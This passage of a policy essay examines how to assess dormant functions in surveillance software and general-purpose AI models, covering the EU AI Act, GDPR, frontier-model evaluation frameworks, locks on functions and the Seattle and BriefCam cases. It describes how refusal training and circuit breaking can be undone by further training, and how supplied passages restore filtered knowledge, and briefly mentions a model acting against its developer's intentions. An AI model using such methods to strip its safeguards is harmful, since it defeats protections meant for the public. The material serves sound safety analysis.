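A broad question may also have an unhelpful answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that red teaming should not be expected to show whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They prefer to ask about *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They and their colleagues found that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in creating intimate images without consent. The comparison dates from early 2024 and would need repeating for current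 models, but it shows that assessors can learn much more by examining a specific use.

Incentives may make a broad assessment even shallower. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a developer finds a misuse it cannot prevent, it must admit to releasing the model despite knowing about that misuse. This gives developers a reason not to look, so Narayanan and Kapoor want outside parties to lead the search for misuses.

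But an assessor does not have to divide the time equally. One day might be enough to sort the dormant functions by likelihood and harm, and the remaining days could go to the few that matter. If face matching accounts for most of the expected harm, as it can in the invented figures used earlier, spending all twenty days on traffic counting would leave most of the risk unexamined.

### How EU law ties assessment to purpose

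The AI Act puts much of the declared-use approach into law. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to check that it meets the Act's requirements. These include the Article 9 requirement to manage the foreseeable risks of the intended purpose and the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

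Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the purpose assessed. Under Article 25, a deployer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, as does a deployer who gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

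In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) considers a hypothetical retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion. The retailer also adds attendance records, performance reviews and a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would likely be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. In this case the law would work as supporters of the declared-use approach hope, because nobody had to assess the system for promotions when the retailer bought it.

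A smaller change is harder to classify. In one variant, the retailer's staff use a settings menu supplied by the vendor to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change. Switching on a dormant function can be similar, although it will often change the system's purpose as well.

The words "foreseen or planned" also let the provider choose whether to include a later change in its first assessment. Including it takes more work at the start, but making the change may then not require a new assessment. If the provider defines the system narrowly, whoever makes the change later has to reassess the system. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice about who bears the burden of reassessment. A provider can therefore cover a dormant function early without departing from the Act's approach.

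Data protection law has a broader trigger for review. Article 35(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the responsible organisation to review, where necessary, whether its processing still matches its impact assessment, at least when the risk changes. This could apply even if the purpose stays the same, for example if the council's ordinary footage became more sensitive because the police began asking for it. However, the organisation itself has to notice the change in risk. The separate EU directive on police data also requires impact assessments, but its article on them contains no such review clause.

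### Does foreseeable misuse include a function one setting away?

Under the AI Act, a dormant function may already be part of a system's intended purpose, which sales materials help define. The council's supplier sells face matching as an optional module, presumably with a brochure that recommends it, so face matching is part of the intended purpose even though this council bought the cameras to count cars. If the brochure proposes searching crowds for people on a watchlist, the supplier is offering a high-risk use and must assess it as such. The supplier's declared use is then wider than the council's.

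Suppose instead that the supplier leaves the face matcher in the package but consistently tells customers not to use it. Matching faces would then be misuse, which under the Act means use outside the intended purpose, including some otherwise lawful uses. Under the Act, misuse is foreseeable only if it may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It is easy to foresee an administrator ticking a box in a menu. On a natural reading, Article 9 therefore covers a switched-off function that staff can easily turn on. The case for including such a function weakens as activation requires more money, work or outside help.

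This reading matters only for high-risk systems, because Article 9 doesn't apply to others. A product intended only for counting vehicles probably isn't high-risk, so its provider would have no duty under Article 9 to consider misuse. The deployer's fundamental rights assessment is also based on the intended purpose, and its requirements don't mention foreseeable misuse. Where a provider does have to consider misuse, it may know nothing about the town, while the council, which knows the town well, can leave the function out of its assessment.

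The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose a wider reading of purpose for general-purpose systems, in which capability helps determine what counts as the declared use. If a provider presents a system as useful across many contexts without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. A provider could not rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

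Providers can respond by clearly excluding high-risk uses everywhere, which is much less work than the exhaustive analysis that Hacker and colleagues feared. This may burden a deployer who later changes the system's purpose. The European Union's 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set out what the original provider owes a deployer who becomes the new provider, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. A provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one owes none of this under that provision. The deployer would then have to assess the system without help from the company that understands it best.

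### Changes that nobody decides to make

Reassessing a system when its use changes works only if somebody notices the change. A provider can alter a system remotely, as BriefCam's provider did. In Schnurr's example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment product with a newer version, which significantly affects the product's accuracy. Whether this requires a new assessment depends partly on what the original one anticipated.

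The change may also happen through ordinary office work. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then use it to compare candidates. The assistant may become a recruitment tool without any purchase or meeting to mark the change. The new use also can't be compared with an original conformity assessment, because general-purpose systems usually have none.

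AI agents pose a harder problem, because an agent that can plan and use a company's other software might take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose nobody deployed it for. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such a case, because it was written for situations in which a person or organisation changes the purpose. With these systems, the deployer might never declare a new use, so an assessment that depends on that declaration might never happen.

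Supporters of the declared-use approach can answer part of this objection with periodic checks. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. The assessor would compare the system with its last assessment, so they would not need a list of every possible use. These checks would add to the compliance burden and find changes late. If changes come at random times and the check is annual, the average delay is six months. That may be acceptable for a gradual loss of accuracy, but it is much less acceptable for face matching at a demonstration. Even so, six months is far shorter than the five years between BriefCam's update and the French police's impact assessment.

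### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's reassessment rules do not yet have any practical effect.

| Rule | What requires new work | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | The provider, or whoever becomes one by making the change | No practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
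| AI Act, Article 25(1)(c) | A new purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk | Whoever changes the purpose | Applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 27(2) | Out-of-date information in a fundamental rights assessment | The deployer | Applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in the risk from data processing | The organisation responsible for the data | Applies now |

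The high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The European Commission published its non-binding draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

A provider that has lawfully sold a type of high-risk system before the rules start may keep selling it without meeting them, provided the design does not change significantly. Under the Commission's draft, systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Switching on code that was already in the product might not count as a design change, so this exemption could cover some of the systems with the most dormant functions.

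One new rule in the AI Act already goes beyond the declared use. According to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under the European Union regulation that added the ban, a provider can break it without intending either use if the system's capabilities or design make such output foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to generate such material.

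Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their argument, then withdrew the example because a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They still thought that refusing to generate any nude images was a worthwhile trade-off for many developers. The EU's rule is narrower because it allows such images with consent, but it requires providers to consider what their systems can produce outside the declared use. Like the US court's remarks on autodialers, the rule takes into account how much effort is needed to reach a capability.

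## The case for assessing whatever a deployer could switch on

Supporters of a wider assessment agree that harm depends on how people use a system, but they doubt that anyone will reliably reassess it when its use changes. They also point out that the council has the most power over the system before signing the contract. So they want the first assessment to cover the functions the council could switch on later, even if nobody plans to use them.

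### Leverage at approval

Before it signs, the council can choose another supplier, ask for a version without face matching, write a condition into the contract or buy nothing. Two years later, the cameras are installed, the staff know the software and the contract has three years to run. The council can still refuse to switch on a function, but getting rid of the equipment that includes it has become expensive.

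Once a system is installed, its dormant functions are also cheap to activate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new face-matching system would cost €400,000, a licence to add face matching to the existing cameras costs €8,000, and officials can spend up to €25,000 without a vote. Councillors would have to vote on the new system, but a single official could approve the licence, even though both would let the police search for the same faces at the same junctions. If an official can activate the function just by ticking a box, there is no purchase to approve.

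Residents can object only to functions they have heard of. If the assessment describes only a traffic count, people at the council meeting will ask about traffic. In France, officers left BriefCam out of their case files, so defence lawyers had no reason to ask what it could do. An assessment that names face matching lets residents and councillors question it while the council can still change the order.

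Deployers may also have a legal reason to assess dormant capabilities. CNIL, the French data protection authority, faulted the interior ministry for leaving facial recognition available to officers, and a deployer can't block a function without knowing it exists.

This argument assumes that somebody decides whether to approve the system. Nobody assessed BriefCam before French units bought it, so a rule about the scope of assessments would have changed nothing. The argument also assumes that decision-makers will use their leverage, but a council that badly wants the cameras may read about face matching and approve them anyway.

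### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, which scholars call the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily. By then, he wrote, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

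*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a young technology are hard to see because the technology is still changing. They become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and organise other things around it.

Software can be hard to withdraw late, even when it can be switched off as quickly as on. By the time an administrator switches off face matching, detectives may have open cases that rely on it and may have given up slower ways of searching. Switching it off also doesn't undo the searches they have already made.

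A switched-off function is often new only to the place that buys it, so an assessor can learn about its effects from places that already use it. Police forces elsewhere have used face matching for years, and the council's assessor can find out what happened there while change is still easy, because nobody in the town depends on it yet. Without such evidence, an assessor who tries to foresee the effects of an unused function may only be guessing, which seems to count against a wide assessment. Collingridge did not expect better prediction to solve the dilemma. The advantage of learning from other places largely disappears for the latent abilities of a new general-purpose model, which people may not have used anywhere.

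### How developers assess general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models already test for abilities that no customer has asked for. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for doing so in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They noted that many proposed rules, including the draft AI Act, focused on risky settings, but argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose a risk even in a setting that seems safe.

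Dormant capabilities can emerge in training without the developer seeking or foreseeing them. They may also go unnoticed after release. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. In the formula for total risk given earlier, this means setting the probability of activation at 1 and considering only the harm. That is defensible for the harms they had in mind, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it would be excessive for traffic software that can also measure queue lengths.

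They also wanted evaluators to bring out latent abilities and to test models with and without outside tools. If an update could increase the risk, the developer should evaluate it before launch, and a large update could mean repeating the whole process.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains similar requirements for providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and providers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

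Providers that sign the code agree to use elicitation that minimises the risk of missing an ability, so that they measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". At a minimum, evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are testing. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools. Expected use includes any product integration the provider is planning or merely considering, and known uses of similar models unless the provider can rule out a similar use of its own model. This comes close to testing reachable capability, because the provider has to consider what other people could realistically connect to the model.

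The code also requires providers to look ahead. Before release, a provider must report why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, the provider must leave a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities its tests may have missed.

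The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that later events have seriously undermined its explanation. Such events include further training, access to new tools and a material change in how people use the model. If the provider makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.

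Surveillance assessors could borrow the idea of stating when a conclusion stops holding. An assessor of the first version of BriefCam could not have listed the facial recognition that came later, but could have written that the conclusion held only while the software did not match faces. Someone would still have had to check each new version, but would have known what to look for.

Some companies make comparable commitments. METR found provisions on elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies it reviewed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators try to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract from a model. They use its most capable settings, the best supporting software and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the tests may include further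 training, because anyone who downloads the weights could also train the model further.

OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a "lower bound" on what may emerge in use. Its framework can apply again if the company lets customers train a released model further or adds significant features, provided the change makes the earlier reports out of date. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

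OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example of such testing. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Few customers would ask for that, so assessors looking only at ordinary programming work would have had little reason to test for it.

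Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) also accounts for progress between assessments. Google sets alert thresholds meant to warn if a model might reach a critical level of ability before the next full assessment. It also tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that likely products would give them.

These frameworks cover much more than declared uses, but mainly for a few very serious harms. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The code lists similar risks, plus large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Under the code, providers should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But the code covers models, not the systems other companies build from them, so following it would not produce an assessment of face matching at the council's junctions. Model developers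 also make most of the judgements about their own models, including whether a change is large enough to need more testing.

### When a dormant capability is worth assessing

A council cannot examine all 256 configurations of a camera package with equal care. Under the proportionate version of the argument, an assessment should cover a dormant capability only when the harm from leaving it out would outweigh the effort of assessing it.

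Let p be the chance that the deployer activates the capability, and r the chance that, if so, a new assessment comes first. Let h be the harm that an early assessment would avert and c the cost of that assessment, measured in the same units. The early assessment makes a difference only if the deployer activates the capability without a new assessment, which has a probability of p(1 − r). The assessor should therefore include the capability when:

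p(1 − r)h > c

Here h is usually smaller than the total harm from activation. If an early assessment would lead the council to allow face searches only for serious crimes, h includes the harm from the other searches but not any harm the permitted ones would still do.

Suppose an assessor gives face matching p = 0.1, r = 0.5, h = 200 and c = 2. (The figures in these examples are invented.) The result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10, which is five times the cost, so the assessment should include it. If p is only 0.001, the result is 0.1, a twentieth of the cost, and the assessor can leave it out.

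With the other figures unchanged, the two sides are equal at p = 0.02, so the assessor only needs to judge whether the chance of activation is above or below one in fifty. If p stays at 0.1, they are equal at r = 0.9, so the declared-use approach is reasonable for this function if a new assessment would come first at least nine times in ten.

How a function is activated affects both probabilities. Staff can switch on number-plate reading by ticking one box, so they may well do it without anyone thinking of an assessment. Suppose p is 0.3, r is 0.1 and h is 20, a tenth of the figure for face matching. The result is 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4, which still exceeds a cost of 2. A moderately harmful function that is easy to activate can therefore be worth including in the assessment.

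Whether an assessment is worthwhile also depends on who pays for it. If 100 councils use the same package and each has a 0.001 chance of activating face matching, the expected saving is 0.1 for each council but 10 in total. A single assessment by the provider, costing 2, would be worthwhile even though no council should pay for one alone. This assumes that the provider's assessment would avert as much harm in each town as a local one, which is optimistic because the provider knows little about the towns.

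Even a tiny probability can justify an assessment if the harm would be very large. If h is 1,000,000 and r is 0.5, then p = 0.001 gives 500. This helps explain why developers test for abilities that hardly any customer will use. It also means an assessor could justify including almost anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. OpenAI limits this by tracking a capability only if, among other conditions, the company can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the capability.

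Of the four terms, c is the easiest to estimate, because it is mostly staff time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, though a council could probably review one camera function in much less. Records from similar deployers can help estimate p and r, but those for r are likely to be worse, because a skipped assessment leaves no document.

The hardest term to estimate is h. An assessor has to judge how bad the harm would be and how much an early assessment would change what people do. They then have to put, say, the freedom to attend a demonstration unobserved on the same scale as staff time. Two careful assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. In the first example, reducing h from 200 to 20 would reduce the result from 10 to 1 and reverse the decision.

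The deployer also has a reason to underestimate p. A council that wants its cameras quickly can say that it will probably never use face matching. An assessor can then propose a condition that the council not activate the function without a new assessment. If the council's estimate is honest, the condition will be a very small burden.

### Whether listing a function can do harm

Naming a dormant function might legitimise it. Once face matching appears in an approved assessment, an official who wants to use it can say that the council has already considered it. The AI Act gives this worry some legal basis. It exempts changes foreseen in the first conformity assessment, so covering a function early can make a later assessment less likely.

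An early assessment that leads people to skip a later one does the most damage when it mentions a function without examining it. In the first example, the function has a 0.1 chance of being activated and, if it is, an even chance that a new assessment would come before activation. If that assessment would also avert 200 units of harm, its expected value is 10. If a one-line mention leads everyone to skip it, those 10 units are lost and the mention itself averts no harm, so the council would have done better to leave the function out. A full early examination would cover much of what the later one would, though with less knowledge of how the council will use the function. The assessment should therefore state that approval covers only the declared use, and list the functions that need a new assessment before anyone activates them.

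Listing a function in an assessment may also reveal it to staff who have never opened the settings menu. When French police headquarters emailed units to remind them not to match faces, some officers may have learned from the email that their software could do so. For the council's cameras, the added risk is small if the supplier already promotes face matching in its brochure.

The danger is greater for general-purpose models. Shevlane and colleagues warned that published results could encourage others to develop dangerous capabilities. They compared this to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was said to be that it could be built. They also advised caution in sharing elicitation techniques, because criminals could use them to draw the same abilities out of similar models.

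Developers can reduce this risk by publishing less than they give to a regulator. When the code calls for a public summary, the provider may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, normally receives the full report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) lets the company redact its risk reports to protect public safety. The company commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

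Redaction undermines part of the case for a wide assessment, because residents cannot object to a function that the council has blacked out. For cameras, the council can usually avoid this problem by naming the function and describing its effects without explaining how to activate it.

A long list may also hide the serious items. If face matching is number 31 of 40, between a night-contrast setting and a French-language menu, a busy councillor will probably miss it. A deployer that hopes nobody will notice the function might prefer a long list. The assessor can rank the functions by p(1 − r)h, discuss the few for which this value exceeds the cost of assessment, and list the rest in an annex so that others can check the choice.

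Even a well-ordered list can create false confidence. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might release risky models because they trust evaluation results too much. A councillor who reads a list of "all dormant capabilities" may assume that the software can do nothing else. A more accurate heading would be "dormant capabilities found so far", followed by the software version and the date of the search.

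## The case for removing or locking unused functions

If the council's traffic software had no face matcher, nobody would need to estimate how likely the council was to use one. Under the third answer, the supplier leaves out every function the declared use does not need, or someone locks it, so the assessor can concentrate on what remains. A function is locked, in this sense, if activating it requires the consent of someone other than the people who want to use it.

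In the previous section's invented example, leaving face matching out of the assessment led to 10 units of expected harm, while examining it took effort equivalent to 2 units. If a lock cut the chance of activation from one in ten to one in a hundred, the expected harm would fall to 1 unit and a full examination would no longer be worthwhile. The assessor would still have to check the lock, but that might take an hour instead of several days.

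Removing the face matcher would prevent a single official from enabling face matching by approving the licence. The council could still buy a separate system, but that would need a vote, so councillors would notice.

### Data protection by design and by default

EU data protection law already contains a general version of this idea. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that, under the principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must define at the outset why it will process personal data and must not process the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. *Data protection by design and by default* requires organisations to build such principles into their systems through technical and organisational measures, with default settings that limit processing to the data each purpose needs. Article 25 of the GDPR sets out this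 duty for most organisations, and Article 20 of the directive on police data does so for police forces.

The duty applies to data processing, and a switched-off function processes no data. An installed but disabled face matcher may therefore satisfy the "by default" part. The duty also falls on the organisation that decides how to process the data, so a supplier can send every customer the same package without breaching it.

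In its decision on BriefCam, CNIL set a stricter standard for software the French interior ministry writes than for software it buys. For the ministry's own programs, such as its video analysis tool Système V, CNIL interpreted data protection by design and by default to mean that the software should contain no functions based on biometric data. For BriefCam, it accepted a lock on facial recognition and described a version without the function only as the ideal. The ministry controls what goes into its own code but can only ask a supplier to leave a function out.

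### How strong different locks are

The measures below are ordered from weakest to strongest, based mainly on how many people have to cooperate before someone can use the function.

| Measure | How someone could still use the function | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A member of staff ignores it or never reads it | The function still works |
| Setting | A user changes it | The change may leave little trace |
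| Administrator lock | An administrator turns the function on | The administrator usually works for the deployer |
| Administrator lock with an automatic alert | An administrator turns the function on, and someone else finds out | The alert comes after activation |
| Licence or key held by another party | The deployer asks, and the other party agrees | The other party may profit from agreeing |
| Version built without the function | The deployer installs different software | An update may bring the function back |

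French police headquarters relied on a written instruction, and CNIL found that this was not enough. A setting is a little better, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether it works. In March 2026, Seattle's mayor announced that police would switch off the number-plate readers in about 400 patrol cars while they worked out how to comply with a new state law. Bick (2026) reports that Phil Mocek, a software engineer, said at a campaign event that the readers were not really off. Mocek cited the website of Axon, the American company that makes them, but had not inspected a patrol car. His claim may be wrong, but residents have no easy way to check it.

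CNIL suggested that the French ministry disable facial recognition from an administrator account, so that ordinary users could not run it. It also wanted the software to send an automatic alert if anyone reactivated the function. The alert would have filled a gap in BriefCam's log, which did not show which function an officer had opened. Someone could still reactivate the function before a new assessment, but the alert would shorten the time it ran without one.

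CNIL suggests alerting the organisation responsible for the data, which here is the ministry itself. That helps if a local unit acts without permission, but not if headquarters wants the function on. A council could make the alert more useful by also sending it to its elected members or the data protection authority.

A lock is stronger when someone outside the deployer holds the key, as in Roubaix, where the town had no administrator account. But suppliers earn money by selling functions, so they may unlock one for any deployer that pays. The council could write into its contract that the supplier may issue a key only after a recorded vote. The lock would then depend on the supplier refusing a paying customer that had not held the vote.

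BriefCam's provider announced a stronger measure on 12 December 2023, four weeks after Disclose's article. According to the press release that CNIL quotes, the 2024 M1 release let customers choose a licence without facial recognition. They could move to a version in which the function was completely disabled and excluded from the user interface and the algorithms. The company said it had designed this for organisations facing strict limits on the technology.

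The announcement could describe more than one kind of removal. If the face-matching code is missing from the installed program, a new key can't restore it. If the code is there but the licence blocks it, the measure belongs one row higher in the table. Customers also had to choose the restricted version, so it was not the default.

Removing a named function may also leave a similar ability behind, such as BriefCam's older search for people of similar appearance. The press release mentions only facial recognition. An assessor would need to test the other searches before accepting the restricted version as proof that officers cannot pick out a person.

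### Axon's promise in Seattle

Seattle's police use Axon software in their Real Time Crime Center, where officers can view more than 500 public and private cameras. The Policing Project, a New York University group that studies police technology, reviewed the centre at the mayor's request. Barnett (2026) covered the review's release on 9 November 2026 for the local news site PubliCola in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*.

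The reviewers found that Axon had committed to disabling new surveillance features by default. That addresses the problem in France, where a new function arrived switched on. But according to Barnett, the reviewers described the commitment as "informal". It is not in the police department's policy manual or in law, so it can change at any time. Gaitán (2026), in *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools*, likewise reports that some of the department's privacy protections rest on informal procedures instead of written ones.

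Even if Axon keeps its promise, only a setting controls whether a feature is on. The promise covers how Axon delivers the feature, but not who may turn it on afterwards or what they must do first. Putting the promise in the contract would make it harder for Axon to abandon, and a rule in the policy manual could require a named official to approve each activation.

Axon funded the Policing Project's work on the company's AI ethics board from 2019 to 2022. The group stopped staffing the board after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. The past funding is a reason to check the review for leniency towards Axon, but the reviewers' point about the commitment is a criticism.

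The day after the review came out, Mayor Katie Wilson approved more cameras, subject to some of its recommendations. Barnett reports in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* that the police agreed to produce a single policy covering all their surveillance, which they had already promised in 2025. That policy could include Axon's commitment, although Barnett does not list it among the changes.

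### Removing an ability from a general-purpose model

A latent ability usually has no separate piece of code that a supplier could leave out. The council's general-purpose model uses the same weights to describe a red bus and a woman in a red coat. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, cites work suggesting that such training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and that further training can bring the ability back. Refusal training is therefore more like switching a function off in the settings than building a version without it.

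*Unlearning* is meant to go further by changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or an ability, but its record is poor. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) summarises earlier findings as showing that a capability is extremely hard to remove from a model after its initial training.

Developers can instead try to prevent an ability from forming by removing text on a dangerous subject before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with biology that has legitimate uses but could also help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and one on the full collection.

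The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to about 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

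O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about the removed subject. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they scored about as well as they would have by guessing. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can compare the options and may find clues in the wording. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

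Researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material. The two approaches performed about equally well before anyone tampered with the models, but filtering held up better under further training. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the new training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles. A deployer who adapts a model to routine work could therefore undo that protection by accident.

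The filtered models did not regain the knowledge from the encyclopedia articles. They also substantially resisted training on the removed subject itself, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). Earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is still not many, since someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think the shortage of good training material may be a bigger obstacle, because the research collection they used and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to create.

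Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. A filtered model could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. Removing knowledge from a model therefore does little if the deployer can connect it to a database containing the same knowledge. Connecting a model to new data is one of the activation steps described earlier.

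O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could use this weakness to control access to sensitive knowledge, as it would with a licence key. It could keep the knowledge out of the model and in a separate database that only trusted users' requests can reach. This works only while the provider runs the model on its own computers, since anyone who downloads a model can connect it to any database.

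The experiment is limited evidence about current products. The models were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers used test questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability, and stronger attacks might recover more of it. As of late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the result as its main example of filtering, so it is unclear whether the result holds for much larger models.

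Filtering training data may not work for every kind of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive language. Describing a pedestrian draws on a broad visual skill that a model probably learns from a huge range of pictures. A developer who removed every picture of a person might also damage the model's ability to tell a cyclist from a bicycle on a stand, an ability the council needs.

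The council couldn't filter the training data, because the developer had finished training the model long before the council bought the cameras. It could ask the supplier to restrict which questions staff can ask the model, though this would lock the product without changing the model. It would be simpler to do without the general-purpose model, since ordinary software can produce a weekly traffic summary from a table of counts.

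### Restricting the reuse of models by law

Locking a function in one product does not stop the developer from selling the underlying model to someone else. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes that the law restrict such transfers. In its hypothetical example, a university hospital trains a model on recordings of consenting psychiatric patients to predict conditions such as depression from a person's voice. An insurance company then obtains the model and uses it on recordings of people who call about a policy.

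The GDPR protects the patients whose recordings went into the model, but it does not apply to anonymous data. If the weights reveal nothing about individual patients, the hospital can pass them on freely. Data protection law applies again when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that this helps much, because people who refuse consent may not get insurance. They argue that the AI Act leaves the same gap because it focuses on particular uses rather than on how models circulate between them.

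Their rule would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. A second rule would require anyone training a model to prove why the data was originally collected and to keep the model within those purposes. Without this second rule, the insurer could obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Developers whose models allow high-risk reuse would also have to register them with a supervisory authority, even if their own purpose was harmless.

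The threat is not purely hypothetical. The heise online interview *AI models* mentions a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

This proposal would prohibit the new use, whereas a reassessment trigger would only require someone to assess it first. It covers dormant capabilities that no technical lock can reach, including those in copies outside the developer's control. However, an insurer that secretly broke the law would still have a working model, so the rule depends on inspectors finding out where models have gone.

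The proposal is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Their developers collect text and images from millions of sources that were created for no common purpose, so a developer could hardly prove that the data had one. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, observe that organisations rarely collect data explicitly to train models and often decide to reuse it later. If regulators applied the rule literally, developers couldn't build many models. If regulators accepted a purpose such as "answering questions", the rule would restrict almost nothing. It is most workable for a specialised model with a known source of data, such as the hospital's.

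### Emergencies, costs and updates

People may need a function before anyone has time to restore it. Seattle tried to prepare for this in 2026 by installing 26 police cameras near its stadiums and leaving them off. According to Barnett, the mayor would switch them on during the football World Cup only if there was a "credible threat". Two councillors objected that officials might not learn of a threat in time, and one of them, Bob Kettle, said this test was "not a professional standard".

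The mayor turned the cameras on for the month-long tournament, citing a credible threat that Barnett describes as unspecified. In November, the mayor included the stadium district in the permanent expansion. Supporters can say the arrangement worked because the cameras were available when officials thought they needed them. But the official who set the condition also decided when it was met, and cameras reserved for emergencies became part of the ordinary network within eight months. Keeping the cameras off at first may still have been useful, since the city obtained an outside review before making them permanent.

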